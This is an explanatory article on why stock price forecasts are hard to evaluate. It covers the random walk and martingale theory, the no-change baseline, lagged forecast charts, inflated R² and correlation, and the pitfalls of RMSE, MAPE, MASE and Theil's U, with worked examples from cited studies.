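# Why stock price forecasts are hard to evaluate: data splits, look-ahead leakage and error measures

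## What is being forecast, and what must an evaluation show?

A stock price forecast is an estimate, made at one moment, of the price of a share or a share index at a later one. People make such forecasts with simple statistical formulas, neural networks, large models pretrained on many unrelated time series, and language models that read the news. The error of a forecast is the difference between the forecast and the actual price. Nearly anyone can get a small error, because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's, which everyone can look up. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is useful. An evaluation must show whether the forecast contains information about the future that the last price does not.

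### Prices, returns and the information a forecast may use

Suppose a share closes at $100 on Monday and at $103 on Tuesday. Its return, the proportional change in price over the period, is (103 − 100) / 100, or 3 percent. Fama (1970) uses this formula in *Efficient Capital Markets*, counting any cash the share paid out in between, such as a dividend, as part of the later price. The log return is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two prices, which is ln 103 − ln 100 = 0.0296, or 2.96 percent. The two returns barely differ here, and Fama treats them as nearly the same for changes below 15 percent.

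Researchers often prefer log returns because they add up across days. If the share falls back to $100 on Wednesday, the ordinary returns are +3 and −2.91 percent, which sum to about 0.09 percent although the owner has gained nothing. The log returns are +2.96 and −2.96 percent, which sum to zero.

Anyone who has the last price can convert a return forecast into a price forecast and back. If a stock closes at $103 on Tuesday, a forecast of $104 for Wednesday is a forecast of a 0.97 percent return. The forecaster already knew the $103 closing price and predicted only the $1 change.

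Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as a function. With p for the price and a hat for a forecast value, it reads:

p̂(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

Here t is the forecast origin, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and h is the horizon, the time from t to the moment being forecast. The information set X(t) is everything that was available at t. The function g is the model, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers its builder estimates from data.

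For example, a forecast made at Tuesday's close for Friday's close has a horizon of three trading days. Its information set contains Tuesday's closing price, all earlier prices, and whatever companies and newspapers had published by then. It excludes Wednesday's opening price and a correction to last quarter's earnings that the company will publish on Thursday, even though both will be in the researcher's database when the model is tested two years later.

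The same rule applies to the parameters, which is one reason researchers divide their data. They use training data to estimate the parameters and validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as one that uses the past 10 days of prices and one that uses the past 60. They keep test data aside until those choices are final, then use it to estimate how well the model will forecast data not used to build it. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook explains in its section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* why this is necessary: how closely a model fits its training data does not reliably indicate how large its errors will be on new data. Because prices are ordered in time, researchers commonly repeat the process while moving the forecast origin forward, a procedure called walk-forward evaluation.

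### The random walk

The usual starting model for a stock price is the random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

p(t+1) = p(t) + e(t+1)

The step e(t+1) averages zero, and nothing in the information set helps predict it. Economists arrived at this model from data before they had a theory for it. In 1953 the statistician Maurice Kendall examined weekly changes in nineteen indices of British industrial share prices, along with cotton and wheat prices, and found very little connection between one week's change and the next. In the passage Fama quotes, it was as if "the Demon of Chance drew a random number" each week and added it to the price.

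Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note in *Stationarity and differencing* that random walks typically show long stretches of apparent trend and then change direction unpredictably. Rallies and slumps on a price chart are therefore poor evidence that anyone could have predicted them.

Share indices also rise slowly over time, and the model can allow for this by adding a small constant, called the drift, to every step. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, took monthly closing values of the S&P 500 index of large American companies from January 1950 to July 2009 and analysed the changes in their logarithms, which are roughly percentage changes. The average change was 0.57 percent a month, the standard deviation was 4.2 percent, and he found no significant correlation between one month's change and those before it. With about 21 trading days in a month, that is a drift of roughly 0.03 percent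 a day and a typical daily move of about 0.9 percent. The drift matters to an investor who holds for decades, but it is too small next to the daily moves to help much in forecasting tomorrow's price.

### Why competition pushes prices towards it

Stock price changes can be unpredictable even though every large one seems to have a reason afterwards. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), a popular account of the research behind that year's economics prize, explains that traders act on a good prediction immediately. Suppose they learn that a share now at $100 will be worth $110 next month. They buy at once, and keep buying until the price is near $110. The predicted rise therefore happens today, and next month's price change reflects only news that nobody had. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* lists competition, relatively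 free entry and low costs of information as the conditions for this.

The economist Paul Samuelson turned the intuition into a theorem. Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (2015, first published in 1965), deduced from a rather general model that the next price change is uncorrelated with earlier ones. The argument is easiest to follow for a futures contract, an agreement to trade something such as wheat on a fixed later date at a price settled now. Let F(t) be the futures price today and S the market price of wheat on the final date. Assume that traders set F(t) equal to the expected value of S, given what they know today. Then:

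E[F(t+1) | X(t)] = E[ E[S | X(t+1)] | X(t) ] = E[S | X(t)] = F(t)

The proof depends on the middle step. Traders who expected to raise their estimate tomorrow would have raised it already, so today's best estimate of tomorrow's best estimate is today's best estimate.

Suppose wheat will cost $120 after a drought or $80 after rain, the two are equally likely, and tomorrow's weather report will reveal which to expect. A contract for that wheat trades at $100 today and will trade at either $120 or $80 tomorrow. The report will move the price by 20 percent, but the expected change beforehand is zero.

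A martingale is a series whose expected next value equals its present value. Fama distinguished this from a random walk. A martingale restricts only the average of the next step, while a strict random walk requires all steps to be independent and come from the same distribution. Competition gives traders a reason to remove predictable gains but not to make every day's moves equally large, and Fama thought that a strict random walk would arise only by a lucky combination of circumstances. He called a market efficient if prices "fully reflect" the available information. His testable version of this was that no trading system using only that information can expect to earn more than the normal return for the risk it takes.

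One way to test the idea is to look at how prices move after news arrives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reproduces a 1986 result by Asquith and Mullins, who averaged share returns around many announcements of dividend increases. Prices jumped with the announcement and showed no clear trend over the following 12 days, so a trader who read the news and bought the next morning was, on average, too late to gain from it.

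### What remains predictable

Forecasting may still be possible. Fama called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis that he did not expect to be literally true, and even where the theory holds, it allows forecasting in several ways.

Investors want a higher return for bearing risk, so a risky share should on average rise faster than a safe deposit even if investors have overlooked nothing. How much this matters depends on the horizon. In the general formula in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), today's price is the expected later payoff, discounted for time and risk. Over a very short interval, the interest rate is nearly zero and the reward for risk is negligible, so the formula reduces to p(t) = E[p(t+1)], which is the martingale again.

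Over several years, discounting can no longer be ignored. Robert Shiller, one of the 2013 laureates, found that when prices are high relative to dividends, they tend to fall relative to dividends over the following years, and the reverse when they are low. Economists still disagree about how much of this reflects changing attitudes to risk rather than mispricing. Either way, evidence that someone can forecast the market over the next five years does not support a claim that they can forecast it for tomorrow.

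Small patterns can also survive because traders can't earn enough from them to make the trades that would remove them. Fama reports an average correlation of 0.026 between one day's log price change and the next for the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, from about the end of 1957 to September 1962. Eleven of the thirty correlations were more than twice their standard error, so some of the dependence was probably real. But a correlation of 0.06, for example, accounts for only 0.06², or 0.36 percent, of the variation in the next day's change, and implies a further rise of about 0.06 percent after a rise of 1 percent.

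Fama also describes trading rules that bought after very small rises and sold after very small falls. Before costs, these rules beat holding the shares by a good margin. Fees of about 0.1 percent for each purchase and sale, the minimum that even members of the New York Stock Exchange paid, wiped out the advantage. Trading is far cheaper now, so a pattern can presumably be smaller and still be worth trading.

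The size of price moves is much easier to forecast than their direction. Fama noted that large daily changes tend to follow large daily changes, but the sign of the later change looks random. The step becomes e(t+1) = σ(t) · z(t+1), where σ(t) is a volatility that a forecaster can estimate at the forecast origin and z(t+1) is an unpredictable draw that averages zero. A trader who expects a large move tomorrow still does not know whether to buy or sell the share, so competition does not remove the pattern. The price is still a martingale but no longer a strict random walk. A model may therefore forecast volatility well, which is useful for managing risk, and still give no information about where the price is going.

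### An error of 50 points

If prices are close to a random walk, there is an obvious forecast to make. The no-change forecast sets the next price equal to the last known one:

p̂(t+h) = p(t)

Forecasters also call the no-change forecast the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it is theoretically the best forecast for a true random walk whose steps average zero, and that a complicated model which beats it in a test on such a series does so by chance. They count stock market data among the series that come close to this case, and add that when better methods do beat the no-change forecast, they often do so by small percentages.

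To compare forecasts, researchers need one number for many errors. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define a forecast error as the actual value minus the forecast. The most familiar summary is the root mean squared error, or RMSE, the square root of the average squared forecast error:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (p(i) − p̂(i))² ]

Suppose an index closes at 5,000, 5,040, 5,010 and 5,060 on four successive days. The no-change forecasts for the last three days are 5,000, 5,040 and 5,010, so the errors are the daily price changes of 40, −30 and 50 points. The squared errors average 1,667, which gives a root mean square error of 40.8 points. The average size of the errors is slightly lower, at 40 points, because squaring gives larger errors more weight. Nau states the general rule that the root mean square one-step error of the no-change forecast equals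 the root mean square of the changes in the series.

Suppose an index stands near 5,000 and its daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1 percent, a little above the figure implied by Nau's monthly data. The no-change forecast, which requires no skill, model or training data, will then have an RMSE of about 1 percent of 5,000, or 50 points. A developer who reports an RMSE of 50 points for a new neural network, or describes it as "99 percent accurate", has therefore reported the volatility of the index.

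RMSE also depends on volatility and the forecast horizon, whatever the forecaster's skill. In a calm year with daily moves of 0.6 percent, the no-change forecast has a one-day RMSE of 30 points. With daily moves of 1 percent, its RMSE at a horizon of 20 trading days is about 224 points, because the variances of independent steps add up and the typical distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps. An RMSE of 100 points would therefore be far worse than the no-change forecast for tomorrow's close, but far better than it for next month's.

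Real skill barely lowers the RMSE. If a forecaster fully exploits a correlation of 0.06, which removes 0.36 percent of the variance of the daily change, the RMSE falls from 50 points to 50 × √0.9964, or 49.91. A forecaster who could explain 5 percent of the daily variance, far more than the old Dow correlations offer, would still have an RMSE of 48.7 points.

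## Why does almost any model look accurate on a price chart?

When a price series is close to a random walk, training a neural network to predict the next price from recent prices pushes it towards repeating the last price. Developers rarely intend to build this no-change forecast, but it looks excellent on a chart.

### How training leads to the last price

Most price forecasters learn by squared error: the training software adjusts the parameters to make the average squared gap between forecast and outcome as small as possible. Suppose the next price is p(t) + e, where the step e averages zero given everything known at t and has variance σ². Whatever forecast f the model makes,

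E[(p(t) + e − f)²] = (p(t) − f)² + σ²

A model can't reduce σ², only the first term, which is zero when f equals the last price. If a share stands at $100 and its daily moves have a standard deviation of $1, the expected squared error is 1 for a forecast of $100 and 5 for a forecast of $102.

*Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) proves the same for forecasts of many steps at once. If prices are a martingale, the best forecast under squared error is a flat line at the last price. Using a bigger network or a longer history does not change this.

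Real prices are not exactly a martingale, but that makes little difference during training. Take an index that has ranged between 4,000 and 6,000 points. A network that has learned only the average level is typically wrong by several hundred points. Copying the last price cuts the error to about 50 points. Also using a weak correlation between daily changes would reduce the error by less than a tenth of a point, as in the earlier example. Random variation in the training data easily hides a gain that small.

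Neural networks often do worse than simply copying the last price. Andreoletti attributes this to the ability of a very flexible model to memorise the random steps in its training data. In the extreme case, the model finds the most similar stretch of the past and predicts whatever followed it. Its error then contains an old random step as well as the new one, so the expected squared error is at least 2σ² per step instead of σ². He tested this on the euro-dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds. He compared PatchTST, a time-series version of the transformer (the network design behind language models), with a linear model whose single parameter multiplies the last price. Over about 233 test sessions, the transformer's average squared error was 1.71 times the linear model's, and it had the larger error in 92 percent of sessions.

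A model can do worse when it predicts tomorrow's price directly than when it predicts the change from today's price. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of training the same two networks on bonds that the holder can exchange for shares. The researchers added each predicted change to today's price, so that version had the no-change forecast built in. Over 29,514 test forecasts, no-change had an RMSE of 2.358 yuan. The networks that predicted changes did slightly worse, at 2.362 and 2.365, and those that predicted prices scored 2.478 and 2.601. When the researchers raised the number of inputs from 9 to 39, the RMSE of the price versions rose to about 2.9. They caution that scaling and training settings also contribute to the difference, so the result does not show that every model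 trained on prices is poor.

Researchers still train models to predict the price itself. *StockBot 2.0* (2026), for example, compares transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Both kinds of model predict the adjusted closing price.

### A curve shifted by one day

If the forecast for each day is the previous day's price, the forecast curve is the actual curve moved one day to the right. Zhou, Stern and Laasri (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions*, describe discovering this in a 2018 project. They fitted a linear regression to Apple's share price and counted a forecast as correct if it came within 2 percent of the next close. It was correct 75.52 percent of the time, which seemed good until they zoomed in on the chart and saw that each prediction was the current day's price. A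 no-change forecast was correct 76.56 percent of the time. The regression failed at the turning points, where a forecast would have been most useful.

In *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an early forecast of Goldman Sachs shares looked almost impeccable until a chart of fewer days revealed what the paper calls "forecasting lag". In *Time Series Analysis of Blockchain-Based Cryptocurrency Price Changes* (2022), an LSTM's predictions also trail the true values by one day. *The naive trap* describes ranking several machine learning models and picking the best ones, then discovering that some of them had learned the no-change rule. Ranking by error can be expected to favor such models, since copying the last price has nearly the lowest error available.

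Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers miss the shift because they judge the horizontal distance between two curves, while the error is the vertical distance. A no-change forecast repeats the previous day's price, so its curve is always one day behind the real one, however far the price jumped. If an index falls 500 points on Thursday, the forecast for Thursday is 500 points too high. The forecast curve drops by the same amount on Friday, and on the chart the two drops seem to coincide.

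The scale of a typical chart makes errors harder to see. On a chart 20 centimetres wide that shows 1,000 trading days, each day takes up 0.2 millimetres, which is thinner than many printed lines. If the vertical axis covers 3,000 points in 10 centimetres, an error of 50 points is 1.7 millimetres tall. Even an error that size is hard to see when prices move steeply and the forecast trails them by a day, because the two lines are only 0.2 millimetres apart horizontally.

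The same no-change rule can also produce a chart that looks wrong. If the forecaster stops receiving prices at a fixed date, the forecast origin, the rule's forecast for the following months is a flat line. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake the flat line for a fault in the model, although it is the best forecast available for a random walk. The attractive chart looks different only because the forecaster receives a new actual price every day.

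Moudiki's *Stock price forecasting with Deep Learning* deliberately produces such charts by plotting one-day no-change forecasts for four European indices and for Google, Apple and Microsoft. The forecasts look nearly perfect, like those in neural network tutorials, but individual errors for Germany's DAX index ranged from about −231 to +155 points.

### Checks that use changes instead of prices

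Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values, which has no time axis, so a small horizontal gap between two lines can't make the forecasts look accurate. This is not enough over a long price history. When Moudiki drew that plot, his no-change forecasts again looked perfect, because an error of 40 points is small beside a range of several thousand.

The remedy is to subtract the last known price from both the forecast and the outcome, then plot the predicted change, p̂(t+1) − p(t), against the actual change, p(t+1) − p(t). A no-change forecast predicts zero every day, so its points form a straight line, and its predictions give no information about the actual change. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a bond closed at 89.67 yuan on 1 July 2024. Their networks forecast 89.87 for the next day, and it closed at 92.69. The forecast price was within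 about 3 percent of the actual price, even though the networks predicted a rise of only 0.20 yuan and the actual rise was 3.02.

The predicted move is the forecast minus the last actual price, not minus the previous forecast. With no-change forecasts, subtracting the previous forecast gives yesterday's actual move. Moudiki's count of correctly guessed directions uses this difference, so it measures only how often one day's move has the same sign as the move before it.

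The other check is to measure the lag. The analyst correlates daily changes in the forecast with daily changes in the actual price, first on the same dates and then with the forecast moved back by one day, two days and so on. If a one-day forecast only repeats the last known price, the correlation is exactly 1 at a shift of one day and close to zero on the same dates. If the forecast repeats that price h days ahead, the correlation peaks at a shift of h days. The peak is hard to see with price levels instead of changes, because their correlation is near 1 at every short shift.

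A peak at the horizon shows that a forecast follows the last price, but the forecast may still be useful, because adding a small, correct adjustment to the last price produces nearly the same peak. In *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (2026), the forecast that minimises squared error correlates most strongly with the present value of the series, not with the value at the horizon. The lag therefore explains why the price chart looks accurate, and the plot of changes is the better test of skill. Even in that plot, a correlation of 0.06 is too weak to see, so a shapeless cloud of points rules out only the large skill that a near-perfect price chart seems to show.

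### Why correlation and R² come out near 1

Many papers add a correlation or an R² to the chart. *CryptoPulse* (2025), which forecasts next-day cryptocurrency prices, uses a correlation between predicted and actual prices with no lag, where a value closer to 1 means greater similarity. R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the actual prices around their average p̄ in the test period:

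R² = 1 − Σ(p(i) − p̂(i))² / Σ(p(i) − p̄)²

The spread in the denominator is enormous for a series that wanders. To see how large, take a driftless random walk of n days whose daily steps have variance σ². The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. Prices k days apart differ by k independent steps, so their expected squared difference is kσ². Two days picked at random from n are about n/3 days apart on average. The expected variance of the price levels is therefore

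½ × (n/3) × σ² = nσ²/6

The no-change forecast has an expected squared error of σ², so

R² ≈ 1 − σ² / (nσ²/6) = 1 − 6/n

This is a ratio of two expected values, so the value for a single price history can differ noticeably from it. For a test period of 966 days, it gives an R² of about 0.994 and a correlation of about 0.997, the square root of R².

R² does not depend on the volatility σ, so a calm index and a volatile share get the same score. It rises with the length of the test, from about 0.976 for 250 days to 0.998 for 2,500. Skill has little effect, since a forecaster who could explain 5 percent of the daily variance would raise R² over 966 days only from 0.9938 to 0.9941.

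### Twenty-nine models against no-change

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) tested how much common models improve on the no-change forecast of the S&P 500. It used daily closes from January 2006 to July 2025 and kept the last 966 days, from September 2021 onwards, for testing. The models received the latest close and eight other inputs, including an index of expected volatility, the federal funds rate, the unemployment rate and three trading indicators computed from past prices.

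Five of the models were linear regressions. The other 24 were neural network configurations: 12 LSTMs and 12 plain recurrent networks, which are simpler and have a shorter memory. Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs of the same configuration give different forecasts. Sitaula and Opitz therefore trained each configuration 30 times and averaged the errors.

| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Correlation with actual price |
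|---|---|---|
| No-change | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Best single-layer LSTM | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best multi-layer LSTM | 54.41 | 0.9971 |
| Best single-layer recurrent network | 56.16 | 0.9970 |
| Best multi-layer recurrent network | 53.97 | 0.9972 |

None of the 29 models had a lower average RMSE than the no-change forecast. Correlations across the study range from 0.9967 to 0.9973, so every model's correlation rounds to 1.00. The no-change forecast's correlation is almost exactly what the random-walk formula predicts. In one passage, Sitaula and Opitz give the best recurrent network's RMSE as 54.62, but two of their tables and the average of a later set of runs agree on 53.97.

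They also averaged the forecasts of ten networks, which removes some of the randomness of training. The averaged recurrent network scored 53.71 and the averaged LSTM 53.90. A Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in squared error is larger than chance would explain, gave p-values of 0.25 and 0.18, so neither differed significantly from the no-change forecast. Sitaula and Opitz acknowledge that this does not prove equal accuracy, because 966 days are too few to detect small differences. The study also covers only one index, one test period and one set of inputs.

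Other researchers have reported large gains from LSTMs on the same task, and Sitaula and Opitz blame three practices for such results. The first is smoothing the prices in the test period, typically with wavelet denoising, which removes small, fast fluctuations. They accept smoothing the training targets, but smoothing the test targets scores the forecasts against prices at which nobody could have traded. The second is comparing models only with each other and not with the no-change forecast. The third is training a model many times and reporting the best run. In their own results, the best of 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly better than no-change, but the averages of the six configurations ranged from 56.16 to 58.79.

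Sitaula and Opitz state that the three practices together can lower a reported RMSE from about 55 points to 34, which would look 36 percent better than a no-change forecast. None of the paper's seven tables includes a run with smoothed targets, so no tabulated result supports this figure, and it is best read as an illustration. Leaving out a baseline cannot change an RMSE, so the whole drop would have to come from smoothing and picking the best run. Sitaula and Opitz put those effects at 10 to 20 points and 1 to 3 points, so reaching 34 takes nearly the top of both ranges.

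A simple calculation shows that the size is at least plausible. Suppose a researcher replaces each test price with the average of that day's price, the one before and the one after. Tomorrow's smoothed price is then

p(t) + [2e(t+1) + e(t+2)] / 3

and the error of the no-change forecast has a standard deviation of (√5/3)σ, or 0.745σ. If the daily steps are independent, its RMSE drops from 53.16 to 39.6 points although the forecast has not changed. If the forecaster may also start from today's smoothed price, which already contains a third of tomorrow's price, the RMSE drops to σ/√3, or 30.7. Scoring no-change against the same smoothed prices would expose part of the problem. It would not expose all of it, because successive smoothed prices share some of the same days, which creates a pattern that a network can learn and a trader cannot use.

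### A gain measured against the wrong baseline

A random-walk benchmark helps only if the researchers compute it correctly. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk (2023), in *The performance of time series forecasting*, compared an LSTM with ARIMA, a standard linear model that here predicts the next change from the previous change and the previous error. They tested both on one-day forecasts of the S&P 500 over 1,005 days from July 2016 to June 2020. ARIMA had an RMSE of 27.2 points, the LSTM 37.4, and the random-walk benchmark 1,066.6. On these figures, ARIMA's error was 97 percent lower than the benchmark's.

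The benchmark cannot be a one-day no-change forecast, because its average error is 34 percent, far more than the index moves on an ordinary day. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk label its chart a simulation, which suggests that the benchmark is a randomly generated path that wandered away from the index. They also report the same benchmark error, 1,066.57, beside ARIMA results for four different test periods, although a real no-change forecast's error would differ in each.

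The paper's other figures allow a rough correction. The LSTM's average error was 21.77 points, or 0.81 percent, which implies an average index level of about 2,700. ARIMA's RMSE was therefore about 1.0 percent of the index, which is roughly the size of an ordinary daily move and so roughly the error of a no-change forecast. It also varied with the market's volatility, as a no-change forecast's error would. It was 19.8 points in a test that began in 2007 and 52.0 points over the last 62 days to June 2020, during the pandemic. The LSTM's RMSE was 1.4 percent, probably worse than no-change. Confirming these comparisons would require the no-change forecast's RMSE over those 1,005 days, which the paper does not include.

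The gains are far smaller against a correct no-change forecast. Zhong and colleagues tested their bond networks on successive half-years. In the second half of 2024, both networks had an RMSE of 1.997 yuan, compared with 2.000 for no-change. Averaging the networks' runs reduced squared error by about 0.5 percent relative to no-change, which was not statistically significant. Both networks did worse than no-change in the first half of 2025, at 2.012 compared with 2.006, and worse by a larger margin in the second half, at 3.02 and 3.05 compared with 3.01. If the data had ended in December 2024, the same experiment would have shown a small gain over no-change.

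## What does RMSE on prices measure, and which benchmark makes it informative?

Subtracting the last known price from both the forecast and the outcome shows what RMSE on prices measures, just as it exposes a misleading price chart.

### The error in a price is the error in its change

For a one-day forecast,

p(t+1) − p̂(t+1) = [p(t+1) − p(t)] − [p̂(t+1) − p(t)]

The last price p(t) cancels. Suppose a share closes at $103, a model forecasts $104, and the next close is $101. The model has missed by $3, whether one compares $104 with $101 or a predicted rise of $1 with an actual fall of $2. If r is the actual return and f the forecast return, the error is p(t) · (r − f), so

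RMSE = √[ average of p(t)² · (r − f)² ]

Useful forecasts of daily returns are small, so the RMSE of a daily price forecast is roughly the price multiplied by the daily volatility. For a $50 share with daily moves of 2 percent, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of about $1. For a $500 share with daily moves of 1 percent, it has an RMSE of about $5, even though that share is less volatile. A ten-for-one split would cut the $5 to 50 cents without changing the forecasting problem. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that converting a series to another currency also changes its errors.

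RMSE on prices is no easier to compare across periods than across shares. During the test period that Sitaula and Opitz used, the S&P 500 rose from about 4,500 points to more than 6,000. RMSE squares each error in points, so a 1 percent miss at 6,000 adds 1.78 times as much to the sum of squared errors as a 1 percent miss at 4,500.

Squaring also gives a few days with large moves a disproportionate effect on RMSE. In a year of 250 trading days, suppose the market moves 0.8 percent on 245 days and 5 percent on the other five. For a no-change forecast, those five days contribute 125 of the 282 units of squared error, or 44 percent. A forecaster with real skill who removes 1 percent of the year's squared error reduces it by 2.8 units. Another forecaster predicts no change on every day but one, when they happen to guess a rise of 0.5 percent and the market rises 5 percent. That guess removes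 25 − 4.5², or 4.75 units, so the lucky forecaster has the lower RMSE.

The mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, is less sensitive to large errors. In the same year, the five violent days account for only 11 percent of it. But Hewamalage and colleagues explain that absolute error favours forecasts of the median, whereas squared error favours forecasts of the mean. They have seen comparisons scored on MAE in which the researchers trained their own model to minimise absolute error and its competitors to minimise squared error. This gives the new model an advantage unrelated to its design.

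### A forecast can contain information and still lose

A return forecast f has a lower expected squared error than no-change if

E[(r − f)²] < E[r²]

Expanding the left side gives E[r²] − 2E[rf] + E[f²], so the condition becomes

E[rf] > ½ · E[f²]

The left side measures how closely forecasts and returns move together. The right side is a penalty for making large forecasts. If both series average zero, have standard deviations σ_f and σ_r, and have correlation ρ, then E[rf] = ρσ_fσ_r and E[f²] = σ_f². Dividing by σ_f leaves

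σ_f < 2ρ · σ_r

With a correlation of 0.05, the forecasts must therefore vary less than a tenth as much as the returns. For a share that moves about 1 percent a day, the forecast moves must typically be below 0.1 percent. A model that regularly predicts moves of half a percent will have a higher RMSE than the no-change forecast, even though its forecasts contain information about returns.

If s is the ratio σ_f/σ_r, the squared error relative to no-change is 1 − 2ρs + s². With ρ = 0.05 it behaves as follows:

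| Standard deviation of forecasts, as a share of that of returns | Squared error compared with no-change |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% lower |
| 10% | equal |
| 20% | 2% higher |
| 30% | 6% higher |
| 50% | 20% higher |
| 100% | 90% higher |

The forecasts in all six rows could come from one model, multiplied by different constants. That suggests the repair, which is to shrink every forecast by a constant c. The best choice is

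c = E[rf] / E[f²] = ρσ_r / σ_f

This is also the slope of a regression of returns on forecasts, without an intercept. In the 30 percent row, c is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, so a forecast of 0.6 percent becomes 0.1 percent. The squared error then drops from 6 percent above that of the no-change forecast to 0.25 percent below it. The largest possible reduction relative to no-change is ρ², whatever the size of the original forecasts. Multiplying forecasts by a positive constant doesn't change their correlation with returns, which researchers call the information coefficient, so this correlation can reveal skill in a forecast whose RMSE is worse than that of no-change.

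The researcher has to estimate c from data that precede the test period. With 1,000 days of data, the estimate in this example has a standard error of about 0.105, while the true value is 0.167. The shrunken forecast beats the no-change forecast only if the estimate falls between zero and 0.333. If the estimation errors are roughly normal, the estimate will fall outside that range about one time in nine.

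### What MAPE, MASE, Theil's U and R² repair

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each error by the actual price:

MAPE = (100/n) · Σ |p(i) − p̂(i)| / p(i)

Dividing each error by the price, as MAPE does, makes a $50 share comparable with a $500 share, but the result still depends on volatility. In Sitaula and Opitz's test, the no-change forecast had a MAPE of 0.817 percent, which is the average size of a daily move. The five linear regressions had MAPEs between 0.848 and 0.876 percent. The regression with the lowest RMSE ranked fourth of the five on MAPE, so the choice between these measures can change a ranking even when no model beats the no-change forecast.

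MAPE is also asymmetric. A $50 miss is a 100 percent error if the forecast was $100 and the share ended at $50, but a 50 percent error if those prices are swapped. It is useless for returns because the actual return, which is the denominator, is often close to zero. A forecast of 0.05 percent for a day with a return of 0.01 percent is off by 400 percent. Hewamalage and colleagues nevertheless regularly find papers at leading machine learning conferences that apply MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1.

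Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid such divisions. It divides the model's MAE in the test period by the average one-step error of the no-change forecast in the training data:

MASE = MAE / [ average of |p(t) − p(t−1)| over the training data ]

MASE has no units and accounts for how much the series usually moves. Because its denominator comes from the training period, a value below 1 does not show that the model beat the no-change forecast in the test period, though many readers take it that way. Suppose an index averaged 2,000 points in training and 5,000 in testing, with an average daily move of 0.8 percent throughout. The denominator is 16 points. In the test period the no-change forecast is off by 40 points on average, so its own MASE is 2.5, and a model that scored 2.4 would look poor although it had beaten no-change. After a turbulent training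 period, a model can score below 1 and still do worse than no-change. Longer horizons also raise the score if the denominator uses one-day moves, since on a random walk the typical error 20 days ahead is about 4.5 times the error one day ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues advise computing the denominator at the same horizon as the forecasts.

Theil's U avoids the mismatch between periods by comparing both forecasts on the same test days:

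U = RMSE of the model / RMSE of the no-change forecast

A U below 1 means the model did better than the benchmark. Price units and the volatility of the test period cancel out. The best network average in Sitaula and Opitz's study gives 53.97/53.16, or 1.015. In the bond study by Zhong and colleagues, the second half of 2024 gives 1.997/2.000, or 0.9985. Days with very large price moves can still decide whether U falls just above or just below 1. The definition also needs checking, because some software uses the same name for a ratio whose denominator contains the prices themselves, which makes it close to zero for nearly any price forecast.

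Researchers who forecast returns usually report the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(r(i) − f(i))² / Σ(r(i) − b(i))²

Here b(i) is a benchmark forecast that was available at the forecast origin. Zero means the model matched the benchmark, and a negative value means it did worse. If the benchmark is a zero return and the price level stays fairly steady, R² is 1 − U². Measuring R² against this benchmark is a much harder test than measuring it on price levels. Sitaula and Opitz's best network average scores about 0.994 on price levels but about −0.031 against a no-change forecast.

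### An R² of 1 percent in index points

Since U = √(1 − R²), an R² of 1 percent multiplies the RMSE by √0.99, or about 0.995. In the S&P 500 test, that would lower the RMSE by 0.27 points, from 53.16 to 52.89. For any small R², the percentage fall in RMSE is about half the R².

A neural network's starting values can change its RMSE by more than an R² of 1 percent would. Sitaula and Opitz attribute 1 to 3 points to reporting only the best training run, which is roughly four to eleven times as much. Their best single-layer recurrent run, with an RMSE of 52.99 points, has an R² of 0.64 percent against no-change. A published table that compares one run of each model can therefore rank the models by chance.

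Some networks vary less between runs. *Neural networks for stock price prediction* (2018) trained a network 100 times on each of two Chinese shares. The standard deviation of the mean squared error across runs was about 0.5 percent of its average for Bank of China and 0.2 percent for the property developer Vanke. A 1 percent improvement in squared error would be about two standard deviations for Bank of China and four for Vanke, so repeated runs could detect it. They would not show whether the improvement would hold in another test period.

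### No change, constant drift or historical mean

An out-of-sample R² depends on the benchmark in its denominator. The no-change benchmark sets the expected return to zero. A constant-drift benchmark always predicts the average return of the training period. The historical-mean benchmark also predicts an average return but updates it each time a forecast is made.

For a share index, the difference between forecasting no change and forecasting the average change grows with the horizon. In Nau's monthly S&P 500 data, the average change was 0.57 percent and the standard deviation 4.2 percent. A forecaster who had known that average and repeated it every month would have had a mean squared error of 4.2², compared with 4.2² + 0.57² for no-change. That gives an R² against no-change of 1.8 percent, even though the forecast is the same every month. If the returns are independent, the same method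 gives an R² of about 0.09 percent on daily returns and about 18 percent on yearly ones. A model with an R² of 10 percent against no-change on yearly index returns may therefore be less accurate than a constant forecast.

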